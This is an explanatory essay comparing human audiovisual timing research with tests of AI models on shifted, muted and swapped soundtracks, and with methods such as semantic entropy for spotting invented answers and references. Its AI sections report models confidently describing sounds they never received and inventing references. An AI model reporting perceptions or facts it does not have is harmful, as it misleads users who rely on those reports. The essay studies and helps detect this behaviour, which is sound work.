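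Gijbels and colleagues tested no early sounds, so they could not locate the peak of anyone's curve. Their results show that tolerance is stable, but not whether the offset is. Grabot and van Wassenhove (2017) provide evidence about the offset in *Time Order as Psychological Bias*. They repeatedly tested the same people's order judgements, both within one sense and between senses, and found that individual biases persisted. They also measured *prior entry*, the tendency for things to seem earlier when a person attends to them. Directing attention changed the perceived order, but not by enough to cancel the differences between people.

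A person's offset also depends on which senses are involved. *True and Perceived Synchrony are Preferentially Associated With Particular Sensory Pairings* (Noel, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) compared simultaneity judgements for sound with sight, sound with touch, and sight with touch in 18 people. Someone with a wide window for one pairing nearly always had a wide window for the others, and the widths for any two pairings shared 81% to 89% of their variance. The points of subjective simultaneity did not correlate significantly between pairings. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Still, these people's offsets for sight and sound could not have been used to correct their judgements of sight and touch.

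### Offsets that move

A few minutes' experience can change an offset, an effect researchers call *temporal recalibration*. In *Recalibration of audiovisual simultaneity*, Fujisaki, Shimojo and colleagues (2004) repeatedly presented a flash and a tone with a fixed lag between them for three minutes, then measured simultaneity judgements in seven people, three of whom co-wrote the paper. The average point of subjective simultaneity was −32 ms after tones that came 235 ms early and 27 ms after tones that came 235 ms late. The difference of 59 ms is about an eighth of the 470 ms between the two exposures.

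The offset may also depend on distance. Sound takes about 3 ms to travel a metre, so footsteps 30 metres away are heard roughly 90 ms after they are seen. In *Depth Cues and Perceived Audiovisual Synchrony of Biological Motion*, Silva, Mendonça and colleagues (2013) showed participants a walking figure made of dots, at simulated distances of 10 to 35 metres, and played a footstep at 19 different lags. The further away the walker seemed, the later the footstep had to be to seem simultaneous. The effect disappeared when they removed most of the distance cues.

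Only four people took part in that experiment, and earlier results conflict. Silva and colleagues cite Sugita and Suzuki, who found a shift of about 3 ms per metre, and two other teams that found no compensation for distance.

If these effects are real, an observer's offset can change even though the observer perceives the lag throughout. Pooling the results from Fujisaki's participants after both kinds of exposure would increase the scatter, even though each person's answers depended on the lag both times. The offset shifts systematically, towards recent lags and perhaps with distance, but an experimenter has to record those conditions to notice.

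### Sensory delay or decision habit?

It is tempting to treat a stable offset as a sign of a sensor that works but is slightly slow. Yarrow and colleagues show why this doesn't follow, using a standard model of order judgements. Signals from the eye and ear take varying times to reach the parts of the brain that compare them. Suppose the light takes d milliseconds longer than the sound on average. A true lag of L then feels like L − d, plus random noise. The observer answers "light first" if the felt lag is above some cut-off c, called the *criterion*. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ,

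P("light first") = Φ((L − d − c)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The answers split evenly when L = c + d, so the point of subjective simultaneity is the sum of a sensory delay and a decision criterion. Yarrow and colleagues give the example of a point at −20 ms. It could come from a delay of 10 ms and a criterion of −30 ms, or from any other pair with the same sum. More trials would measure the sum more precisely without separating its parts.

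Simultaneity judgements have the same problem, because the observer needs two criteria, one for early sounds and one for late ones. Suppose a person's answers change from "different" to "same time" at −100 ms and back at 100 ms. These answers fit a delay of zero with criteria at −100 and 100 ms, but they also fit a delay of 10 ms with criteria at −110 and 90 ms. Researchers often take the midpoint of the two boundaries as the delay, which assumes the criteria are equally far from zero.

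Yarrow and colleagues doubt that assumption. The brain's response to a brief flash probably lasts longer than its response to a brief sound. A person may still be seeing the flash when a late sound arrives, and so judge the two to be simultaneous. An early sound, however, has already faded when the flash appears. This would shift the midpoint towards late sounds even if both signals took equally long to arrive.

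Their own experiment, which asked both questions on every trial, contains a more extreme example. When they judged a pair simultaneous, many participants didn't try to guess the order and each consistently gave one default answer. After exposure to synchronous pairs, the average boundaries of the simultaneous range were about −99 and 147 ms. Someone with those boundaries who always answers "light first" when unsure will appear to have a point of subjective simultaneity of −99 ms, while someone with identical perception who always answers "sound first" will appear to have one of 147 ms. Both offsets would be stable, and the 246 ms difference would come entirely from what each person says when unsure. Yarrow and colleagues left these default answers out of their analysis.

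They used the same experiment to re-examine recalibration. They exposed participants to tones that came 150 ms before a flash, with it, or 150 ms after it, and analysed 18 people. The averages they report imply these boundaries:

| Exposure | Boundary for early sounds | Boundary for late sounds | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound 150 ms early | −122 ms | 142 ms | 10 ms |
| Sound and flash together | −99 ms | 147 ms | 24 ms |
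| Sound 150 ms late | −96 ms | 162 ms | 33 ms |

Exposure to early sounds mainly moved the boundary for early sounds, and exposure to late sounds mainly moved the boundary for late ones. A change in sensory delay alone would have moved both boundaries by the same amount, so Yarrow and colleagues conclude that people probably became more lenient about the order they had just experienced. They concede that a change in delay would produce the same pattern if both criteria also loosened. The evidence for late sounds is weaker, because the boundary did not differ significantly from its position after synchronous exposure.

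Fujisaki and colleagues anticipated the objection that recalibration changes decisions rather than perception. They used an illusion in which two balls move towards each other and seem either to pass through each other or to bounce. A sound near the moment they meet makes bouncing more likely, and participants don't have to judge its timing. The lag at which the sound worked best differed by 48 ms between the two exposures, close to the 59 ms in the simultaneity task. Yarrow and colleagues reply that a person also needs a criterion for calling something a bounce. *A model based comparison of three theories of audiovisual temporal recalibration* later tested three explanations against simultaneity judgements. A shift in delay and a change of criterion each explained the group's results better than the third theory did, which leaves the original dispute open.

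### Finding the offset without asking about time

Ipser, Agolli and colleagues (2017), in *Sight and sound persistently out of synch*, looked for offsets in tasks where participants never judged timing. One task used the *McGurk effect*, in which lip movements change the speech sound a person hears; people often hear "da" when the sound "ba" is paired with lips saying "ga". In the other, participants repeated words from a distorted recording, which is easier when they can see the speaker's lips. In both tasks, the experimenters varied the lag between voice and lips over nine values from −500 to 500 ms and looked for the lag at which the lips had the most influence or the words were easiest to recognise.

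The analysis covered 33 of the 36 adults. The best lag for the voice averaged 91 ms for the McGurk effect and 113 ms for the distorted words. The equipment cannot explain these lags, because its timing error averaged only 4 ms when checked with an oscilloscope. People also differed widely.

Ipser and colleagues tested each person twice on each task, either on the same day or a week apart. Best lags in the two sessions correlated 0.62 in the same-day group and 0.44 in the next-week group. The next-week correlation comes from only 16 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.77. It was significant because they used a one-tailed test, which looks only for a positive correlation. The evidence for stability is therefore fairly good over an hour but thin over a week. The two groups' correlations did not differ significantly, which is some reason to expect a person's best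 lag to last.

A person's best lag on one task did not predict their best lag on the other. Correlations between tasks were at most 0.26 and not significant, while those within a task were at least 0.57. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the weak correlations between tasks, since two measures with a reliability of 0.57 could correlate up to 0.57. Ipser and colleagues suggest that each person has several personal equations, because different tasks use different brain networks with their own delays.

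They use both results to argue that offsets are not only a matter of bias. A habit of answering "same time" cannot help someone recognise a distorted word. A general tendency to attend to sound or to sight should shift the best lag in the same direction on both tasks and so produce a positive correlation, which they did not find. This makes a single, general bias unlikely, although a task-specific bias would still fit the results.

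Another objection is that lips usually start to move before the voice begins, so a late voice may give the listener more time to use the lip movements. That could explain why the average best lag was about 100 ms. Ipser and colleagues answer that everyone heard the same kinds of recordings, so the extra time would not explain why individuals differed in a repeatable way.

They also propose delaying the sound by each person's best lag, as a hearing aid might. At that lag, people recognised 12 percentage points more words than when voice and lips were in sync. This probably overstates the benefit, because the highest of nine noisy scores will usually be above the score at zero lag, even for someone with no offset. The gain was larger in people whose best lag was later, which suggests that part of it is real, but only a new set of trials at the chosen delay could show how much.

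The implicit tasks are evidence that sensory offsets are real, but they don't show that these offsets cause the ones in people's explicit judgements. In earlier work, the same group found that each person's best lag for the McGurk effect correlated negatively with their point of subjective simultaneity from order judgements. People whose speech perception worked best with a late voice tended to judge an early voice as simultaneous. Explicit methods can also give inconsistent results. *Differences in perceptual latency estimated from judgments of temporal order* found that judgements of order, simultaneity and duration gave inconsistent estimates of the same delay.

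Participants who always answered "sound first" when unsure still gave different answers when the lag was large, so an offset from a decision habit does not make a report confabulated.

### No group of fabricating observers

Everyone in these experiments could see the flash or face and hear the sound. The results can therefore help estimate how often grounded reporters have a stable offset, but not how often reporters who make up their answers have one. Without that second rate, we cannot tell from these experiments how strongly a stable offset favours grounding.

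The researchers also excluded some of the people most likely to have been guessing. Cecere and colleagues excluded four of their 34 volunteers because their answers were inconsistent and did not fit a curve. Ipser and colleagues excluded three whose best lags were more than 400 ms from zero. These exclusions are sensible for studying normal perception, but they make orderly curves look more common than they are.

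A fabricator who always gives the same answer would produce a flat curve with no peak, as in the table above. One who guesses at random would also produce a flat curve, apart from noise, and its highest point might fall at 250 ms one week and at −375 ms the next. A peak that stays in the same place is therefore better evidence of perception than an answer that never changes.

Even a stable peak could come from a participant who ignores the stimuli. In half of their conditions, Ipser and colleagues presented the lags in order, starting with the earliest sounds and moving to a later lag every 15 trials. If an experimenter used that order for simultaneity judgements, a participant could answer "same time" only in the middle of the session. This would produce a smooth curve with a peak near zero, and repeating the session a week later would produce the same curve. Presenting the lags in random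 order, as Ipser and colleagues did in their other conditions, removes that cue.

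## AI models tested with shifted, muted and swapped sound

The human experiments had no reporters who fabricated their answers. AI models can provide them, because an experimenter can delay, mute or replace a video's soundtrack, or test a model that receives no sound. Researchers have run such tests on networks built only to measure the lag between sound and picture, and on general models that answer questions about video in words.

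### Networks that measure the lag

SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman described in *Out of time* (2016), finds the lag between a speaker's voice and mouth movements. One part of the network turns a short stretch of mouth images into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a short stretch of sound. Training on unlabelled video makes the two lists similar when the sound and the mouth movements match.

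*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) explains how the search works. For every five frames of video, the software measures the distance to the sound at each lag up to one second either way. The lag with the smallest distance is the estimated offset. The *confidence* is how far that distance falls below the median. With invented distances, the search might look like this:

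| Lag tried | Genuine track, 200 ms late | Unrelated track |
|---|---|---|
| −400 ms | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| −200 ms | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| 0 ms | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 200 ms | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 400 ms | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Best lag | 200 ms | −400 ms |
| Confidence | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The search gives a best lag for both tracks. For the unrelated track, that lag depends on small chance differences, so another stretch of the same video would probably give a different one. The genuine track should give 200 ms for every stretch. *Seeing Voices* (2025), which used SyncNet to select training videos, notes that background noise and singing also lower the confidence, even when the offset is small.

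People who build video datasets already treat a steady lag as a sign that the lag is real. For the lip-reading dataset *LRW-1000* (2018), researchers ran SyncNet on all the utterances from each video and averaged the distances. If the lag varied between utterances or exceeded seven frames, they aligned the video by hand. Genuine recordings can have large constant lags. *On the Audio visual Synchronization for Lip to Speech Synthesis* (Niu, 2023) reports that, in one dataset, SyncNet estimated offsets of around 80 ms for most speakers but 200 to 250 ms for a chess teacher. The likely cause is a delay in that speaker's equipment or editing.

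By the same reasoning, a lag that varies during a clip would be a stronger sign of fake video than a large but constant one. Testing for this requires an estimator that is steady on genuine video, and SyncNet isn't steady enough over short stretches. *PVSync* (2026) reports that the errors in SyncNet's single-window estimates have a standard deviation of 6.35 frames, or about 250 ms at 25 frames a second, compared with 1.93 frames for the newer PVSync network. With 12 frames of context, PVSync finds the correct lag 92.7% of the time and SyncNet 80.0%. These scores use SyncNet's whole-clip estimates as the true values, so they would not reveal an offset that the networks share.

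The 2019 work on adversarial attacks used confidence rather than wandering lags. It proposed flagging clips with small changes designed to make speech-recognition software fail, because such changes should weaken the match between voice and lips. This approach is less promising against a forger who generates new lip movements. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020) trained a lip-sync network to judge its generator's output, then used SyncNet's distance and confidence to score the resulting videos. Such a generator is trained to produce the same match that the forensic test checks, so a steady lag with high confidence cannot show that a video is authentic.

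Estimating the lag is harder for sounds other than speech. *AV-SyncBench* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave networks an original video and a copy with shifted sound, and counted how often the original got the higher synchrony score. Synchformer, a network trained to estimate offsets, was right 51% of the time for shifts of 50 ms, 58% for 200 ms and 66% for 500 ms, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was poor but rose with the size of the shift, as human accuracy does, and a default answer could not produce that pattern.

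A model can measure timing without recognising what made the sound. In an example from *FATE* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a synchronisation model gave a dog's bark a higher match score with a video of a violin than with a video of the barking dog.

### Three edits to the soundtrack

General models take in video, sound and text and reply in words. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, tested whether such models use the sound or infer it from the picture. They chose videos of accidents, such as falls and breakages, in which the picture creates a strong expectation of a particular noise. They then made three edits, leaving the picture unchanged each time:

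- *Shift* moves the soundtrack about two seconds earlier or later.
- *Mute* replaces it with silence.
- *Swap* replaces it with the soundtrack of another video.

For the Shift test, the prompt asked whether sound and picture were synchronised and, if not, which came first and by how much. For the other two tests, the prompt asked the model only to describe what it heard, or what it saw and heard. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, sorted the free-text replies into categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

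| Model | In sync | Shifted | With sound | Muted | Own sound | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
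| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Qwen3-Omni was right about every original clip but almost no shifted ones, because it answered "in sync" for 98% of the shifted clips. It would have scored perfectly on a test with only original clips.

A model that often reports shifts will be right about some of them by luck, so its accuracy on shifted clips doesn't show whether it is sensitive to the shift. Comparing how often it reports a shift in shifted and unshifted clips is more informative. Wen and colleagues give enough figures for a rough comparison, counting every shifted clip for which a model named a direction, right or wrong, as a reported shift.

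| Model | Original clips called out of sync | Shifted clips called out of sync |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 45% | about 67% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 16% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 26% | about 25% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 46% | about 41% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 64% | about 47% |

Only Gemini-3.1-Pro reported shifts much more often in shifted clips than in original ones. Its d′, the measure of discrimination used for human observers, is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is low for a two-second shift. MiMo-V2.5 and Ming-Omni-2.0 reported shifts about as often in original clips as in shifted ones, and Nemotron-3-Omni reported them more often in the originals. These three models' answers vary a good deal from clip to clip, but the variation has little to do with the shift or, for Nemotron-3-Omni, runs opposite to it. The three are closer to guessing than to repeating one default answer.

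Wen and colleagues found that when models did report a shift, they got its direction wrong about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. Gemini-3.1-Pro again did better. Judging by its figures, it named the wrong direction in roughly 30% of the shifts it reported.

The researchers also varied the size of the shift in a separate set of videos. Gemini-3.1-Pro was more accurate on large shifts than on small ones, while Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o-4.5 failed at every size, even those that should have been easy to detect. Gemini-3.1-Pro's judgements therefore depend partly on the sound's timing, even though the model called almost half of the original clips out of sync and, on those clips alone, looks much less reliable than Qwen3-Omni.

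### A model that received no sound

Wen and colleagues also questioned GPT-5.5 through an interface that gave it only the pictures, so any report it made about the sound had to be confabulated. For a clip whose sound was 2.39 seconds late, it replied that sound and picture appeared synchronised. It cited the impact of a man's fall as a clear point of comparison and added that any offset was probably under 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. When asked whether a swapped soundtrack matched its video, it answered "yes".

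The first reply includes a specific event and a margin of error, as a careful measurement would, so such detail is poor evidence that a model has used the sound. The researchers print only a few of GPT-5.5's replies, too few to show how often it would have said it could not hear anything.

The results for muted clips suggest that models with access to the sound often do much the same. Five of the six models described sounds in more than 80% of the muted clips, and those sounds cannot have come from the soundtrack. The prompt may have encouraged these descriptions by asking the model to describe "the audio you hear", which implies that there is some sound.

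The Swap results are harder to interpret. The prompt didn't ask whether the sound belonged to the picture, and a model got credit only if its description treated the two as mismatched. A model that accurately described the new soundtrack without mentioning the mismatch could have been marked wrong. Low scores show that models rarely point out a mismatch, but some descriptions may still have been grounded.

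### What training changed

Qwen3-Omni samples only two video frames a second, which Guan and colleagues say is too few for fine synchrony judgements. This could explain the model's default answer when the shift is small, but probably not when the shift is two seconds, which spans four frames.

Training provides better evidence that the information is there. Wen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-Omni on correct answers about edited clips. They then trained it to prefer the better answer in each of 10,000 pairs, drawn from both edited clips and ordinary video. In one example, the preferred answer places a visible fall at about 5.0 seconds and the sound of impact at about 3.1 seconds, while the rejected answer places them at the same time.

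Training raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the synchrony test from 34.3% to 83.1%. The test has an original, a delayed and an early version of each video, so a model that always answers "in sync" scores 33.3%, close to Qwen3-Omni's score before training. On videos from a different source, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 56.4%. The trained model was less accurate on smaller shifts, as expected if it uses timing. Its scores on four general tests of video understanding changed little.

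Training the model to detect shifts barely improved its performance on muted and swapped clips. After the researchers added examples of those edits to the training, its average accuracy across all three tests was 28 percentage points higher than the original model's. A model may therefore use the sound for one kind of report but not for another.

### "In sync" as a default answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SyncRA*, found the same default with a simpler question, "Is the audio in sync with the video?" They tested each of 176 clips of people talking twice in sync, once with the sound two seconds early, and once with it two seconds late. Qwen3-Omni as released and five versions with further training all answered "in sync" for 97% to 99% of the clips. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on in-sync and shifted clips, was between 49.4% and 50.1%. Always giving the same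 answer would score 50%.

A model that always gives the same answer might still assign slightly different probabilities to the alternatives, so Xu and colleagues checked whether shifting the sound made "out of sync" relatively more probable. It did in 51.1% of comparisons for the released model, which is indistinguishable from chance, and in about 55% for two of the further-trained versions, which is slightly more than chance would explain. These versions may register the shift weakly, but it almost never changes their answer.

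The model's internal activations represent roughly when things happen in both the sound and the pictures, and they contain more timing information than its answers do. Xu and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the released model's activations to predict how much of the clip had elapsed. The average error was 9.0 seconds using the sound activations and 5.7 seconds using the picture activations, compared with about 31 seconds when they shuffled the times.

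The model largely lacks a link between sound and video. After giving it ordinary further training, the researchers could use its activations for a stretch of sound to pick out the simultaneous stretch of video, and the reverse, only 13% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Their own method, which trains the activations for simultaneous sound and video to resemble each other, raised this to 97%. Yet the model trained this way still answered "in sync" 97.4% of the time, so good internal information about timing doesn't guarantee a grounded report of it.

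The improved link did affect answers to another question. Xu and colleagues asked which scene was visible while someone spoke a certain phrase, then swapped sections of the sound, the pictures or both. The correct answer changes unless both are swapped. They counted a phrase as correct only if the model answered correctly for the original and all three swapped versions. The released version of Qwen3-Omni got 13% of phrases right, compared with 34% after ordinary training and 62.5% after training with the new method.

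They also tested what these answers depended on. They ran the model on a clip and on a version with swapped pictures, then copied the picture activations for the moment of the phrase from the second run into the first. This changed the answer in 83% of the cases that the models had answered correctly after ordinary training, and in 93% after the new method. Those answers were grounded, although the same models gave a default answer when asked about synchrony.

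Newer tests of open models show similar weaknesses. In *AVTRACE*, Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues (2026) asked five of them whether sound and picture were synchronised in 1,000 clips, of which 444 were. The models scored between 41% and 50%, all below the 55.6% they would have scored by always answering "no". Qwen3-Omni scored 43.5%, close to the 44.4% it would have scored by always answering "yes". The models differed in how often they said "yes", so one shared default answer does not explain every score.

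### Moving a sound to another action

In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026) used clips that each show four actions, with an unrelated cue sound added during one of them. They moved the whole soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, so that the cue fell during a different action. They then asked OmniVinci, an open model, which action was taking place when the cue sounded, a question to which "in sync" was not a possible answer.

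| Shift | Clips tested | Chose the original action | Chose the newly correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 603 | 35.7% | 22.7% |
| 8 seconds | 1,457 | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| 16 seconds | 938 | 34.3% | 29.4% |

OmniVinci chose the original action more often at every shift. This is puzzling because the cue is artificial and, once moved, should no longer point to that action. Perhaps the original action tends to be more prominent, or to come at a point in the clip that the model tends to choose. If so, some of OmniVinci's correct answers on unedited clips, where its accuracy was 44.3%, come from a shortcut rather than from the timing of the cue.

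The answers may depend partly on timing. The newly correct action was chosen more often as the shift grew, and the difference between the 4-second and 16-second shifts is larger than chance would easily explain. But different clips qualified for the test at each shift, so the clips used at larger shifts could have been easier.

Jeong and colleagues also changed how the model selects an answer. They compared its scores for each option with sound and picture aligned and misaligned, then raised the scores of the options that alignment favoured. At a shift of 16 seconds, selection of the newly correct action rose to 35.6% and selection of the original one fell to 26.9%. They did not retrain the model, so the information needed for some of these correct answers was already available but had too little influence on the choice.

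### Timestamps that are several seconds early

Some models make a different kind of error when asked at what second a sound begins. In *Not in Sync*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four fairly small models that take sound and text but no pictures: Voxtral-Mini-3B, Qwen2-Audio-7B, Kimi-Audio-7B and Aero-1-Audio. The recordings included everyday sounds, talks and music. Their *Temporal Bias Index* is the average of the reported time minus the true time, which is the offset defined earlier.

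The offsets were mostly between 5 and 7 seconds early, while a network trained specifically to detect sounds was less than a second early on the same recordings. The errors also mostly had the same sign. For example, one model's offset was 6.0 seconds early, and its average error, ignoring sign, was 6.9 seconds.

These errors changed when the recording got longer, whereas a constant offset should stay the same. They otherwise look like the errors of a real but miscalibrated measurement. The table shows the average size of the error for sounds that the models identified.

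| Model | 5-second clips | 30-second clips | 120-second clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 0.85 s | 4.33 s | 22.62 s |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.54 s | 4.96 s | 24.04 s |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.55 s | 2.10 s | 23.60 s |
| Aero-1-Audio | 2.18 s | 6.10 s | 25.05 s |

Voxtral's error increased 26-fold as the clips became 24 times longer, so it stayed at just under a fifth of the clip's length. Yao and colleagues describe the increase as far more than proportional, which these figures don't support. If sounds were equally likely to start at any point, always guessing the middle of the clip would give an average error of a quarter of its length, or 1.25 seconds in the shortest clips and 30 seconds in the longest. Three of the models clearly beat that in short clips, but none beats it by much in the longest.

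The direction of the error also changed with clip length, with answers often late in short clips and early in long ones. On one set of recordings, Qwen2-Audio's late answers in 5-second clips were late by 2.1 seconds on average, and its early answers were early by 0.6 seconds. In 120-second clips, the averages were 4.8 seconds late and 24.7 seconds early.

A default answer would produce this switch. A model that always outputs "10 seconds" is 5 seconds late on average if the sounds begin at 5 seconds on average, and 30 seconds early if they begin at 40. A model that tracks the time with a slope below 1 would also produce it. If its report is 5 seconds plus half the true time, it is 2.5 seconds late in the first case and 15 seconds early in the second. The switch rules out a constant offset but does not distinguish a compressed time signal from a default answer.

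### Is there a slope?

Yao and colleagues do not report a slope, but one of their experiments allows a partial estimate. They placed sounds in each fifth of a clip and measured the average size of the error. Voxtral's errors were smallest in the middle and largest at the ends, as we would expect if its answers were biased towards the middle.

The sizes of the errors limit how flat the answers can be. In a 10-second clip, a sound in the first fifth begins at about 1 second, taking the middle of that fifth. Voxtral's average error there was 1.7 seconds, so its average answer cannot have been later than 2.7 seconds. A sound in the last fifth begins at about 9 seconds, and with an average error of 1.4 seconds, the average answer cannot have been earlier than 7.6. The answers therefore rose by at least 5 seconds while the true time rose by 8, giving a slope of at least 0.62. The same calculation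 for other lengths gives these minimum slopes:

| Clip length | Voxtral | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 20 seconds | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 30 seconds | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 40 seconds | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50 seconds | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 60 seconds | −0.13 | 0.33 |

A default answer would have a slope of zero, so Voxtral's reports on short clips and Qwen2-Audio's reports at every length tested cannot be default answers, although Qwen2-Audio's errors are large. The calculation cannot settle whether Voxtral gave default answers on clips of 50 seconds or more, because a minimum slope of zero is compatible with both a default answer and a noisy signal. Voxtral's average error on 60-second clips was 21.5 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds if it had always answered "30 seconds".

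These limits depend on exactly where the sounds fell within each fifth and on the averages being correct. But in nearly every case, Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation identical to the average, which is very unlikely to be a real result and suggests a mistake in the analysis or the table.

Another experiment suggests that the answers depend on the sound. The researchers made short and long versions of nine kinds of sound, such as a knock or a closing door, by cutting or repeating the recording. For both models tested, the average error was 1.1 to 3.2 seconds larger for the long version of every sound. A model that ignored the recording would not show this difference, provided that the short and long sounds began at similar times.

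The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Yao and colleagues examined Qwen2-Audio's *attention* (the weights that control how strongly each part of the input influences the model's processing) on a 30-second clip of a talk. In early layers, the weights were concentrated at the edges of the clip. In later layers, they peaked where the speaker said certain key phrases. The researchers suggest that the model locates the phrases correctly, but that the early concentration at the edges distorts the time it reports.

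The later peaks make it plausible that a real timing signal exists. But they come from a single clip, and the model could attend to a phrase to identify the words without using the phrase's position to produce a number. It is also unclear why a preference for the edges would pull answers towards the middle, as Voxtral's errors suggest. Testing the explanation would require changing the attention weights and seeing whether the reported time changed.

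The newer models in Zhang and colleagues' tests still make errors of several seconds. Asked when a sound or event begins, Qwen3-Omni was within one second for 43% of the clips, with an average error of 3.2 seconds. Google's small open model Gemma4-E4B was within one second for 27%, with an average error of 6.3 seconds, though it received only the first 30 seconds of each clip. Qwen3-Omni's score may be inflated, because the researchers used it to refine some of the reference times.

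Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on start times also fell sharply when it received the questions without sound or pictures. Its timestamps therefore depend on the recording to some extent, although it answers "in sync" almost regardless of how the soundtrack is shifted.

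## Asking the same factual question many times

An experimenter can delay a soundtrack by two seconds and see whether a model's report changes, but can't change most facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Asking about such a fact repeatedly gives no information about the slope, meaning how much the report changes when the truth changes. It can still help detect invented answers if they vary more than remembered ones.

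If many training texts record a fact, the model should assign nearly all the probability to the correct answer, and sampling will return it almost every time. If no text records the fact, there may be nothing to favour one answer over another. The probability then spreads over many answers and the samples disagree, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a model that hasn't learned the fact will not favour any one answer.

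### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a score in 2024. They sample ten answers to a question at temperature 1 and have another language model group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group only if each *entails* the other given the question, meaning that neither can be true without the other.

"Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", so they go into the same group. "Launched on 1 October 1998" entails "launched in 1998" but not the reverse, so these two go into separate groups. In one of the researchers' examples, this split made a model look uncertain about when a television service launched, when it had only varied how precisely it gave the date.

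The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. The full version replaces these shares with probabilities calculated from the model's token probabilities. The simpler version performs about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

If all ten answers name the same city, there is one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the answers split 4/3/2/1 between four cities, it is 1.28:

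| City | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Second | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Third | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

Ten different cities would give ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so ten identical answers score zero whether they are right or wrong.

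### How well the score predicts errors

Researchers usually judge such a score by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Suppose three right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have entropies of 1.28 and 0. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 1.28 is higher than all three right answers, which gives three points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with two right answers, for half a point each, and is lower than the third, for no points. The AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. It would be 1 without the wrong answer at 0, which never varied.

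Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, and it had an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy calculated from exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The researchers used open models from 2023 and withheld the passages that contained the answers, because otherwise the models made too few errors to study.

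The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes that the method was not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that the score of 0.790 understates how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes.

The method needs an extra step for long texts, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. High entropy over those answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

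### Asking for the authors of a suspect reference

Repetition is useful for checking references, which models often invent. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked several models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. By that test, 47% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles were invented.

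They then compared two ways of questioning a model about its own references. In the *direct* method, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and counted the "yes" answers. In the *indirect* method, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. The same model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, where two witnesses can easily agree on "yes" but will struggle to invent the same details.

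For GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 0.878, about the same as the 0.887 of the best direct question. The indirect method was better for ChatGPT and for the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods worked best. None of the methods worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

The method can fail because some inventions are stable. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman each time. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. GPT-4 probably named them because the invented title resembles one it associates with them. That association gives the same names on every repeat, so asking more times would not have exposed the invention.

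Conversely, a real paper sometimes looks invented because the model has learned its title but not who wrote it, and so guesses at the authors.

### Errors that never vary

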